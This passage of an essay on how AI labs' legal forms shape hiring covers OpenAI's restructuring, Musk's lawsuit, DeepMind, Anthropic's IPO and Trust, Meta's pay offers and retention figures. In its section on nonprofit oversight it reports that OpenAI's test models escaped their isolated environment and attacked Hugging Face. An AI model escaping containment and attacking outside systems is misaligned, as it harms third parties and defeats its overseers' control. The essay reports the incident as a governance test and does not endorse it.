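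The Foundation will receive extra shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years, which would narrow the gap. The critics worry that this gives the nonprofit a reason to favour speed over caution. Staff who joined OpenAI because the profits from an extremely powerful technology would belong to everyone have still lost much of what they were offered.

Public wording is easier to change than any of these terms. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. The deletion may have little legal effect, because the attorneys general required the nonprofit's formal mission to stay the same, but candidates are more likely to read a mission statement than a certificate of incorporation.

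The value of the surviving promises also depends on whether the nonprofit uses its powers. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed and had met no resistance. His testimony is some evidence that the nonprofit's control is real.

A more serious test came that July, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests on 27 June but advised that stopping them "was not required". OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about the earlier warning signs. The critics also found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff to help it oversee the company, and rated OpenAI "potentially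 noncompliant" with the duty to consider only the mission in such decisions.

The nonprofit's board has since become slightly more independent. The OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, as a director with no vote on the company's board. Kolter has no vote there either. The Foundation's other nine directors sit on both boards.

### Musk's trial

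Musk's lawsuit went to trial in April 2026. As a donor and co-founder who could afford years of litigation, he was far better placed than any employee to hold OpenAI to its early promises. His lawyers argued that Altman and Brockman, with Microsoft's help, had abandoned the charity's mission and enriched themselves. According to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*, he asked for hundreds of billions of dollars in damages, Altman's removal from the board and an end to OpenAI's for-profit status.

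David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified for Musk about how nonprofits normally behave. According to The Mendocino Voice (2026), he said that OpenAI's nonprofit gave up significant value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and again in the recapitalisation, without properly assessing what it got in return. The questions he was answering assumed Musk's version of the facts. He estimated that he had earned at least $300,000 from the case. An OpenAI lawyer said the nonprofit's stake was now worth about $200 billion and asked whether there was any part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that it could have had more. A large endowment would not replace the control that OpenAI had advertised to recruits.

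OpenAI denied that anyone had promised it would stay a nonprofit forever. It also argued that Musk had donated without conditions and had known about and supported plans for a for-profit arm. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), its lawyers attributed the lawsuit to resentment and a wish to damage a competitor. The denial is stronger against Musk than against the twelve former employees. Musk had discussed a for-profit structure with the other founders in 2017, whereas the employees said OpenAI was still citing nonprofit control to job candidates after Anthropic had become a competitor.

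On 18 May the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits, so they did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding and said substantial evidence supported it. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. If he persuades that court that he sued in time, it would probably send the case back for another trial instead of deciding itself whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

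Time limits would be a problem for employees too, because OpenAI moved away from its original form in stages. In California, someone generally has three years to sue for fraud after discovering the facts. Suppose a researcher joined OpenAI in 2016 because it was a nonprofit, and a court decided that she should have understood the change when OpenAI announced its capped-profit company in March 2019. Her deadline would have been March 2022, more than two years before OpenAI proposed to end nonprofit control. If she had sued in 2019, OpenAI could have replied that the nonprofit was still in charge and that she had lost nothing yet.

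## How other AI labs recruit, with and without nonprofit status

OpenAI's staff, pay and products changed along with its legal form, so its history cannot show how much the form helped it recruit. Its rivals recruit from the same small pool of researchers but have different legal forms. The table compares five of these rivals.

| Lab | Legal form | What ties it to its mission | What staff can own |
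|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Part of Google, an ordinary company | Google's own policies | Shares in Google's parent, Alphabet |
| Meta's AI lab | Part of Meta, an ordinary company | Its managers' intentions | Shares in Meta |
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Directors' duty to weigh its public purpose; a trust that can choose most of them | Shares in Anthropic |
| Allen Institute for AI | Nonprofit | Its charitable purpose and the bar on paying out profits | No shares in the lab |
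| LawZero | Nonprofit | Its nonprofit purpose and the bar on paying out profits | No shares in the lab |

### DeepMind's attempt to become more independent

Google bought DeepMind, a London start-up, for $400 million in 2014. According to Sifted, the lab then operated largely independently for years, using Google's money and computers, and was free to do long-term research on subjects such as protein folding and safety. DeepMind therefore offered researchers much of what OpenAI did in 2015, and it paid better. Its British accounts for 2016 show staff costs of $138 million for about 400 people, or $345,000 each. OpenAI spent roughly $140,000 per person that year, although some of its staff had joined partway through.

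DeepMind's managers still wanted a different legal form. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021) reports that they negotiated with Google for years because they thought a single company should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. OpenAI's founders had started a nonprofit partly for the same reason. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the options included a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. Alphabet ended the talks in April 2021, and DeepMind got an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives.

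Google had clear reasons to refuse. It had paid for DeepMind's research for seven years, and in 2019 it wrote off £1.1 billion that the lab owed it. A founder can choose a new lab's legal form on her own, but after selling the lab she needs the owner's consent to change it, and the owner has less reason to agree as the lab becomes more valuable.

The failure of DeepMind's talks over independence is a rough test of whether staff cared about legal form, because their pay, colleagues and projects stayed the same. DeepMind's leaders had told staff about the plan at a retreat in 2017, but there was no public revolt like the one at OpenAI in 2023 when it fell through. However, staff lost only the hope of independence, which many may never have taken seriously. If a researcher would have given up $50,000 a year for an independent DeepMind but thought it had a 20% chance of happening, she lost something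 worth $10,000 a year to her when the talks ended, and few people would resign over that amount.

Military work provoked more visible opposition. DeepMind's founders had sold the company on the understanding that Google would not use its technology for military purposes. In 2024 nearly 200 DeepMind employees, about 5% of its staff, signed a letter asking Google to end its military contracts, according to *Time*. In February 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to build AI for weapons. Alex Turner, a researcher at the lab, resigned in 2026 and described his failed attempt to stop Google from giving the US Department of War very broad use of its models.

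These objections were to what Google did, but DeepMind's legal form was part of the problem, because an independent DeepMind could have turned down a contract that Google wanted to sign. DeepMind's staff might have cared more about the 2021 talks if they had known which decisions Google would later make for them.

In August 2026, DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. According to Fortune (2026), the change shocked London staff, and minutes later news broke that Jeff Dean, Google's longtime chief scientist, was leaving with several other prominent researchers. Engineers told Fortune they feared the "firewall" between DeepMind and Google was breaking down. Google disputes this and says the lab keeps its research autonomy.

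DeepMind's legal form had not changed, since Google had owned it for twelve years. The firewall was informal and seems to have depended heavily on Hassabis. Some staff had apparently already stopped counting on him. A former employee told Fortune (2026) that he was "known but not seen", and not nearly as inspiring as people said Dario Amodei was at Anthropic.

Dean's explanation has more to do with legal form. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes an interview in which Dean said that leaving a public company gave him more leeway to pursue scientific discoveries, including through decisions that might not be in a company's purest financial interests. A nonprofit would offer that leeway, but so would a private company with patient investors. Dean had also spent decades at Google and could be choosy about his next employer.

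### Anthropic's trust

Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021 and wanted a structure that would commit the company to safety while letting investors earn a profit, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). They began with a public benefit corporation and later added the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic describes the Trust as an independent body of five people with no financial stake in the company, who can choose and remove a growing share of its directors.

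Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026. The cover pages of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it had to file first, set out who would have power over the company afterwards:

- The Trust elects and removes a majority of the directors.
- A company belonging to the seven founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.
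- Employees other than the founders get a special class of stock that votes only on certain limited matters.

These special shares carry votes but no right to any money. Staff and founders hold their wealth in other shares.

Under this arrangement, people with nothing to gain from higher profits can replace most of the board, a safeguard that an ordinary public benefit corporation does not offer candidates. But unlike the nonprofit form, the arrangement does not make profit less tempting. Anthropic's founders and staff can still become very rich if the company puts profit first, and the Trust has to notice and stop them.

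*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes from the filing that Anthropic's founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. Mowshowitz expects the founders to run the company indefinitely, with the Trust taking over once enough of them have left. He thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Anthropic says the Trust works to hold the company to its mission, and one of its newest members is Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve. Bernanke would bring authority and experience of crises to a dispute with management, but a researcher worried about dangerous models might have preferred an expert on that danger.

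Giving employees a say over the Trust could help or harm safety. If the Trust wanted to delay a model and the delay would cut the share price by 30%, an employee with $10 million in shares would lose $3 million and would have good reason to side with the founders against the Trust. OpenAI's staff had a similar financial interest when its board dismissed Altman in 2023. But if the trustees became careless about safety, employees who had joined for the mission might be the most willing to correct them.

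The filing also gives mixed evidence about the mission itself. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, thinks the company wants every investor to know that its product poses existential risks to humanity. Mowshowitz found only brief mentions of existential risk in the same document and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He expected some of this from a company trying to sound normal to investors. But a filing that reassures investors may well unsettle job candidates, who have the opposite worry.

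Anthropic has revised its stated purpose once. In its 2021 certificate of incorporation, it promised AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", and in later versions it promises AI for humanity's long-term benefit. Willison (2026) found the change in documents that another researcher had obtained from Delaware. He notes that Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, does not have to file the yearly public tax documents that a nonprofit does. The new wording is hardly a betrayal, but the change was harder for outsiders to find than OpenAI's changes.

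### What Anthropic pays

*Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that Anthropic's staff cost it an average of $106,920 each per month in the third quarter of 2026, or nearly $1.3 million a year. *Anthropic 人力成本曝光* (杨, 2026) cites a Business Insider breakdown in which stock awards made up $1.1 billion of the quarter's $1.7 billion total. The rest, about $450,000 a year per person, went on salaries, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 for staff software engineers, a senior grade.

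A nonprofit could legally match the $450,000, but without stock its whole package would be worth 65% less than Anthropic's. That gap is about as large as the cash sacrifices OpenAI asked of Goodfellow and Tulloch in 2016. Those two were exceptional recruits with exceptional offers, but by 2026 a nonprofit would have had to ask an average Anthropic employee to make nearly as large a sacrifice.

The true gap is larger, because accountants value stock awards at their price on the day of the grant, which leaves out later gains. Anthropic went public at $83 a share, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth*, puts the combined holdings of its 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of $44 million each. At least 400 early hires have $100 million or more.

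The average may overstate what most staff hold. The seven founders have about $19.9 billion each, or $139 billion in total. If the $232 billion includes their shares, everyone else has about $17.5 million on average, and most recent hires probably have much less. Staff also cannot sell all their shares at once. People other than the founders could sell up to 10% on the first day and another 35% after the company reports its 2026 results. The value of the rest was uncertain, because the share price had fallen from $111.50 at opening to $88.30 two days later, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).

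### How Anthropic tries to find people who care

Amodei has reportedly wondered whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes one of Anthropic's responses. Every candidate has a "culture interview". One candidate recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety and revenue. Two former employees said the question was new, although posts on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, suggest that interviewers were already using it in 2025.

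Asking candidates whether they would accept losing the value of their shares for the sake of safety is a weak test of motives, because anyone can say yes. Some candidates pay coaches more than $4,000 to prepare for interviews, which is little compared with a package worth over $1 million a year. One person wrote on Blind that they had admitted they would be unhappy if the stock went to zero, and that the interviewer did not seem to like the answer. Penalising candid answers may put off some of the applicants Anthropic wants. The question could still be useful as a warning, since someone who dislikes the idea may decide to work elsewhere.

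Anthropic's refusal to negotiate pay probably reveals more about a candidate's motives. Someone who turns down a $2 million offer to accept $1.3 million from Anthropic gives up $700,000 a year, which she can't fake with words alone. But she may expect Anthropic's shares to rise, and before the listing, a purely selfish researcher could have accepted the same offer as a good investment.

The company's leaders care about this because committed staff want committed colleagues. Amodei told Fortune that Anthropic had done an extraordinarily good job of giving everyone "faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". A safety researcher who expects her colleagues to support a costly delay has more reason to join than one who expects them to revolt. Rapid hiring makes that faith harder to sustain. Anthropic had five times as many staff in September 2026 as at the end of 2024, so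 at least four-fifths of them had been there less than two years.

The founders have also tried to show that they are not in it for the money, by pledging to give away 80% of their shares. At the listing price, each would keep about $4 billion. A founder whose shares rose in value by another $1 billion would keep $200 million of the gain. The pledge resembles nonprofit status in limiting how much the founders gain from the company's growth. It is weaker because founders can choose the causes and can change their minds until they hand over the shares. It also covers only the seven founders, and the company's other staff have made no such collective promise.

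Candidates can learn something about Anthropic from what it has turned down. It refused a deal that would have given the US military unrestricted use of its technology, and lost government contracts as a result. It also limited access to Mythos, its most capable model for cybersecurity. Axios warns that these decisions may not have reduced Anthropic's overall revenue, since the Claude app topped the American app charts after the military dispute. A candidate might reasonably be more impressed by a refusal that clearly lost the company money.

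According to The State of AI, Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a letter warning that "the world is in peril". One resignation is weak evidence about a staff of 5,300, but the Trust and the culture interviews should have helped to keep someone in his job.

### Meta's offers in 2025

In the summer of 2025 Meta tried to catch up with its rivals by offering researchers more money than almost any employee had ever earned. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, set up a new lab and contacted many candidates himself. Meta had huge computing resources and a stated mission of giving everyone a "personal superintelligence". But it was an advertising company with ordinary shareholders, and few people thought of it as the most careful or idealistic place to build AI. Its offers are therefore the closest thing to a test of how well money attracts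 researchers with little help from a mission.

Altman said in June that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, and that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Within weeks, Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, and several of his colleagues had left for Meta, where Zhao became chief scientist of its new lab. Altman told the remaining staff that people motivated by a mission would beat people motivated by money.

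*Wired* reported in July that Meta had approached more than a dozen people at Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up Mira Murati founded after she left OpenAI. Most of the offers were worth $200 million to $500 million over four years, and nobody had accepted yet. Andrew Tulloch, who had worried about the pay cut when OpenAI tried to hire him from Facebook in 2016, was among those who refused. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that his offer could have been worth $1.5 billion over six years, but Meta called that description inaccurate. Tulloch joined Meta that October.

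A refusal can also be a stage in bargaining, so a count of refusals may include people who would accept a higher offer. Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down about $125 million over four years, according to *The New York Times*. He accepted after Zuckerberg met him and doubled the offer.

Anthropic's staff seem to have been among the hardest to hire away. Amodei said in July 2025 that many of them had turned Meta down, and that some would not even talk to Zuckerberg. He refused to match individual offers because he thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague. This looks like strong evidence that a mission can appeal to staff even at a company that is not a nonprofit.

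But many of the people who refused Meta's offers were also choosing the better investment, whether they knew it or not. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025. Suppose a researcher then held $10 million in shares and turned down $100 million from Meta. By the time of the listing, her shares would have been worth up to $240 million, less any dilution from new shares. Her employer could not have told whether she refused for the sake of the mission or because she expected to become richer.

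Meta had trouble keeping some of the people it hired. *Wired* reported in August 2025 that two researchers had gone back to OpenAI after less than a month. Kabir mentions an unnamed researcher who left Meta in September 2026 after one year, despite a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Such packages usually pay out over several years, so anyone who leaves early probably gives up most of the money, though that may not matter much to someone who is already rich.

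Anthropic's listing could eventually help nonprofits recruit. An extra $1 million a year matters a great deal to a researcher with student debts and hardly at all to one with $40 million. Company shares make nonprofit salaries look poor to new graduates, but they may also make older colleagues rich enough to ignore salary. The listing may soon put thousands of people in that position. Some of them might work for a nonprofit for very little, though others will retire or start companies.

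### Two labs that stayed nonprofits

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set up the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle in 2014 to do AI research for the common good. The institute has since concentrated on openness, and publishes its OLMo language models with their data and code so that other researchers can study how they work. Nonprofit status makes this easier to sustain, because shareholders would probably object to giving rivals everything they need to copy a product. But OpenAI's retreat from openness showed that nonprofit status does not guarantee it.

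Nonprofit status has not always been what drew recruits to the Allen Institute. Metz reported in 2017 that Luke Zettlemoyer, a professor at the University of Washington, had turned down a Google job paying more than three times his salary of about $180,000. He joined the institute because it let him keep teaching. If Google's offer was $540,000, he gave up at least $360,000 a year for an arrangement that any employer could have offered. He later held a research post at Facebook alongside his professorship.

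The institute also offered some of its staff a chance at wealth without giving them shares in the lab, by letting researchers turn their work into start-ups. One of these, Xnor.ai, was sold to Apple in 2020 for a reported $200 million, and its co-founder Ali Farhadi returned three years later as the institute's chief executive. This resembles Altman's plan to give OpenAI's researchers shares in Y Combinator companies. But the institute's approach requires the people with the most valuable ideas to leave to profit from them. Deitke worked at the institute before he co-founded a start-up and went to Meta.

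Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited scientists in AI, launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to develop what he calls "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. LawZero said at the launch that it is a nonprofit to insulate it from market and government pressures that could compromise safety. OpenAI's founders and DeepMind's managers had the same concern, although Bengio added pressure from governments.

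By its launch, LawZero had about 15 researchers and had received about $30 million from donors. That would pay for 23 people for a year at Anthropic's average cost per employee, with nothing left for computers. The Allen Institute has more to spend. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chip company Nvidia committed $152 million to its open models, but Anthropic spends that much on its staff in a little over eight days.

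Neither lab needs to outbid Anthropic for thousands of people. LawZero has so few jobs that, by Jones's argument, it may be able to fill them with people who will accept lower pay. It is likely to have more difficulty later if its ideas work and it needs to train large models, because it would then need more staff and far more money, as OpenAI did in 2017. Bengio's reputation also helps LawZero recruit, but that advantage will not grow with the lab. Some researchers would take a pay cut to work with him whatever the lab's legal form, just as some joined OpenAI to work with Sutskever.

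### What moves between labs can and cannot show

The most widely quoted figures on researchers' moves come from SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles and other data. In 2025 it estimated the share of each lab's recruits who were still there after two years.

| Lab | Still there after two years | Legal form at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | Public benefit corporation with a trust |
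| Google DeepMind | 78% | Part of an ordinary company |
| OpenAI | 67% | Capped-profit company under a nonprofit |
| Meta | 64% | Ordinary company |

SignalFire also estimated that OpenAI's engineers were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as the reverse. For DeepMind, the ratio was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. These figures are a starting point at best, because an investor publishes them partly to attract attention and the online profiles behind them can be outdated or wrong.

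OpenAI was the only one of the four labs under a nonprofit, yet its retention was lower than that of DeepMind, which has belonged to a profit-seeking company since 2014. This is some evidence that nonprofit control is not a powerful reason to stay. The evidence is not strong, because OpenAI's staff had recently lived through the board crisis and the dispute over exit agreements, and retention might have been even lower without the nonprofit.

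Growth distorts the comparison too. A lab hiring quickly will take more people from its rivals than it loses to them, even if nobody prefers it. Suppose two labs have 1,000 engineers each, and the first hires 400 people in a year while the second hires 50. If a tenth of each lab's recruits come from the other, the first gains 40 engineers from the second and loses five. The ratio is 8 to 1, although the engineers may have no opinion about either lab's legal form. Growth also gives people good reasons to stay, such as interesting jobs and quick promotion. By September 2026 Anthropic's revenue had reached $6.6 million per employee, by Fried's figures, while 杨 gives estimates of $3.2 million for Meta and $2.5 million for Google.

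Rising shares can keep people at a lab after they have lost interest in it. If Anthropic had hired a researcher in March 2025 and promised her $1 million in shares over four years, those shares could have been worth as much as $24 million by the listing, with more than half still unearned. Resigning then would have cost her up to about $14 million. If she also valued the company's legal structure at $50,000 a year, nobody could tell from her decision to stay.

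Researchers also want to work at a lab that is doing well. When DeepMind lost prominent people in the summer of 2026, its staff were worried about their independence, but Google's best released model was also behind those of Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and at least one Chinese lab, as Fortune reported at the time. People could have left for either reason. Restrictions on leaving make DeepMind's figures even harder to interpret. Business Insider reported in 2025 that some of DeepMind's British staff had agreed not to join a competitor for up to a year after leaving. The lab paid them in the meantime, but a year is a long time to be away from AI, and some may have stayed to avoid it.

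Better evidence would come from people with offers from two labs, like the young biologists whose competing offers showed how much salary they would give up for scientific freedom. An interviewer could ask a researcher choosing between LawZero and Anthropic how much more LawZero would have to pay if it were a company with the same work and colleagues. Labs already know which offers their candidates turn down, and a lab planning to change its legal form could ask them that question before and after the announcement.
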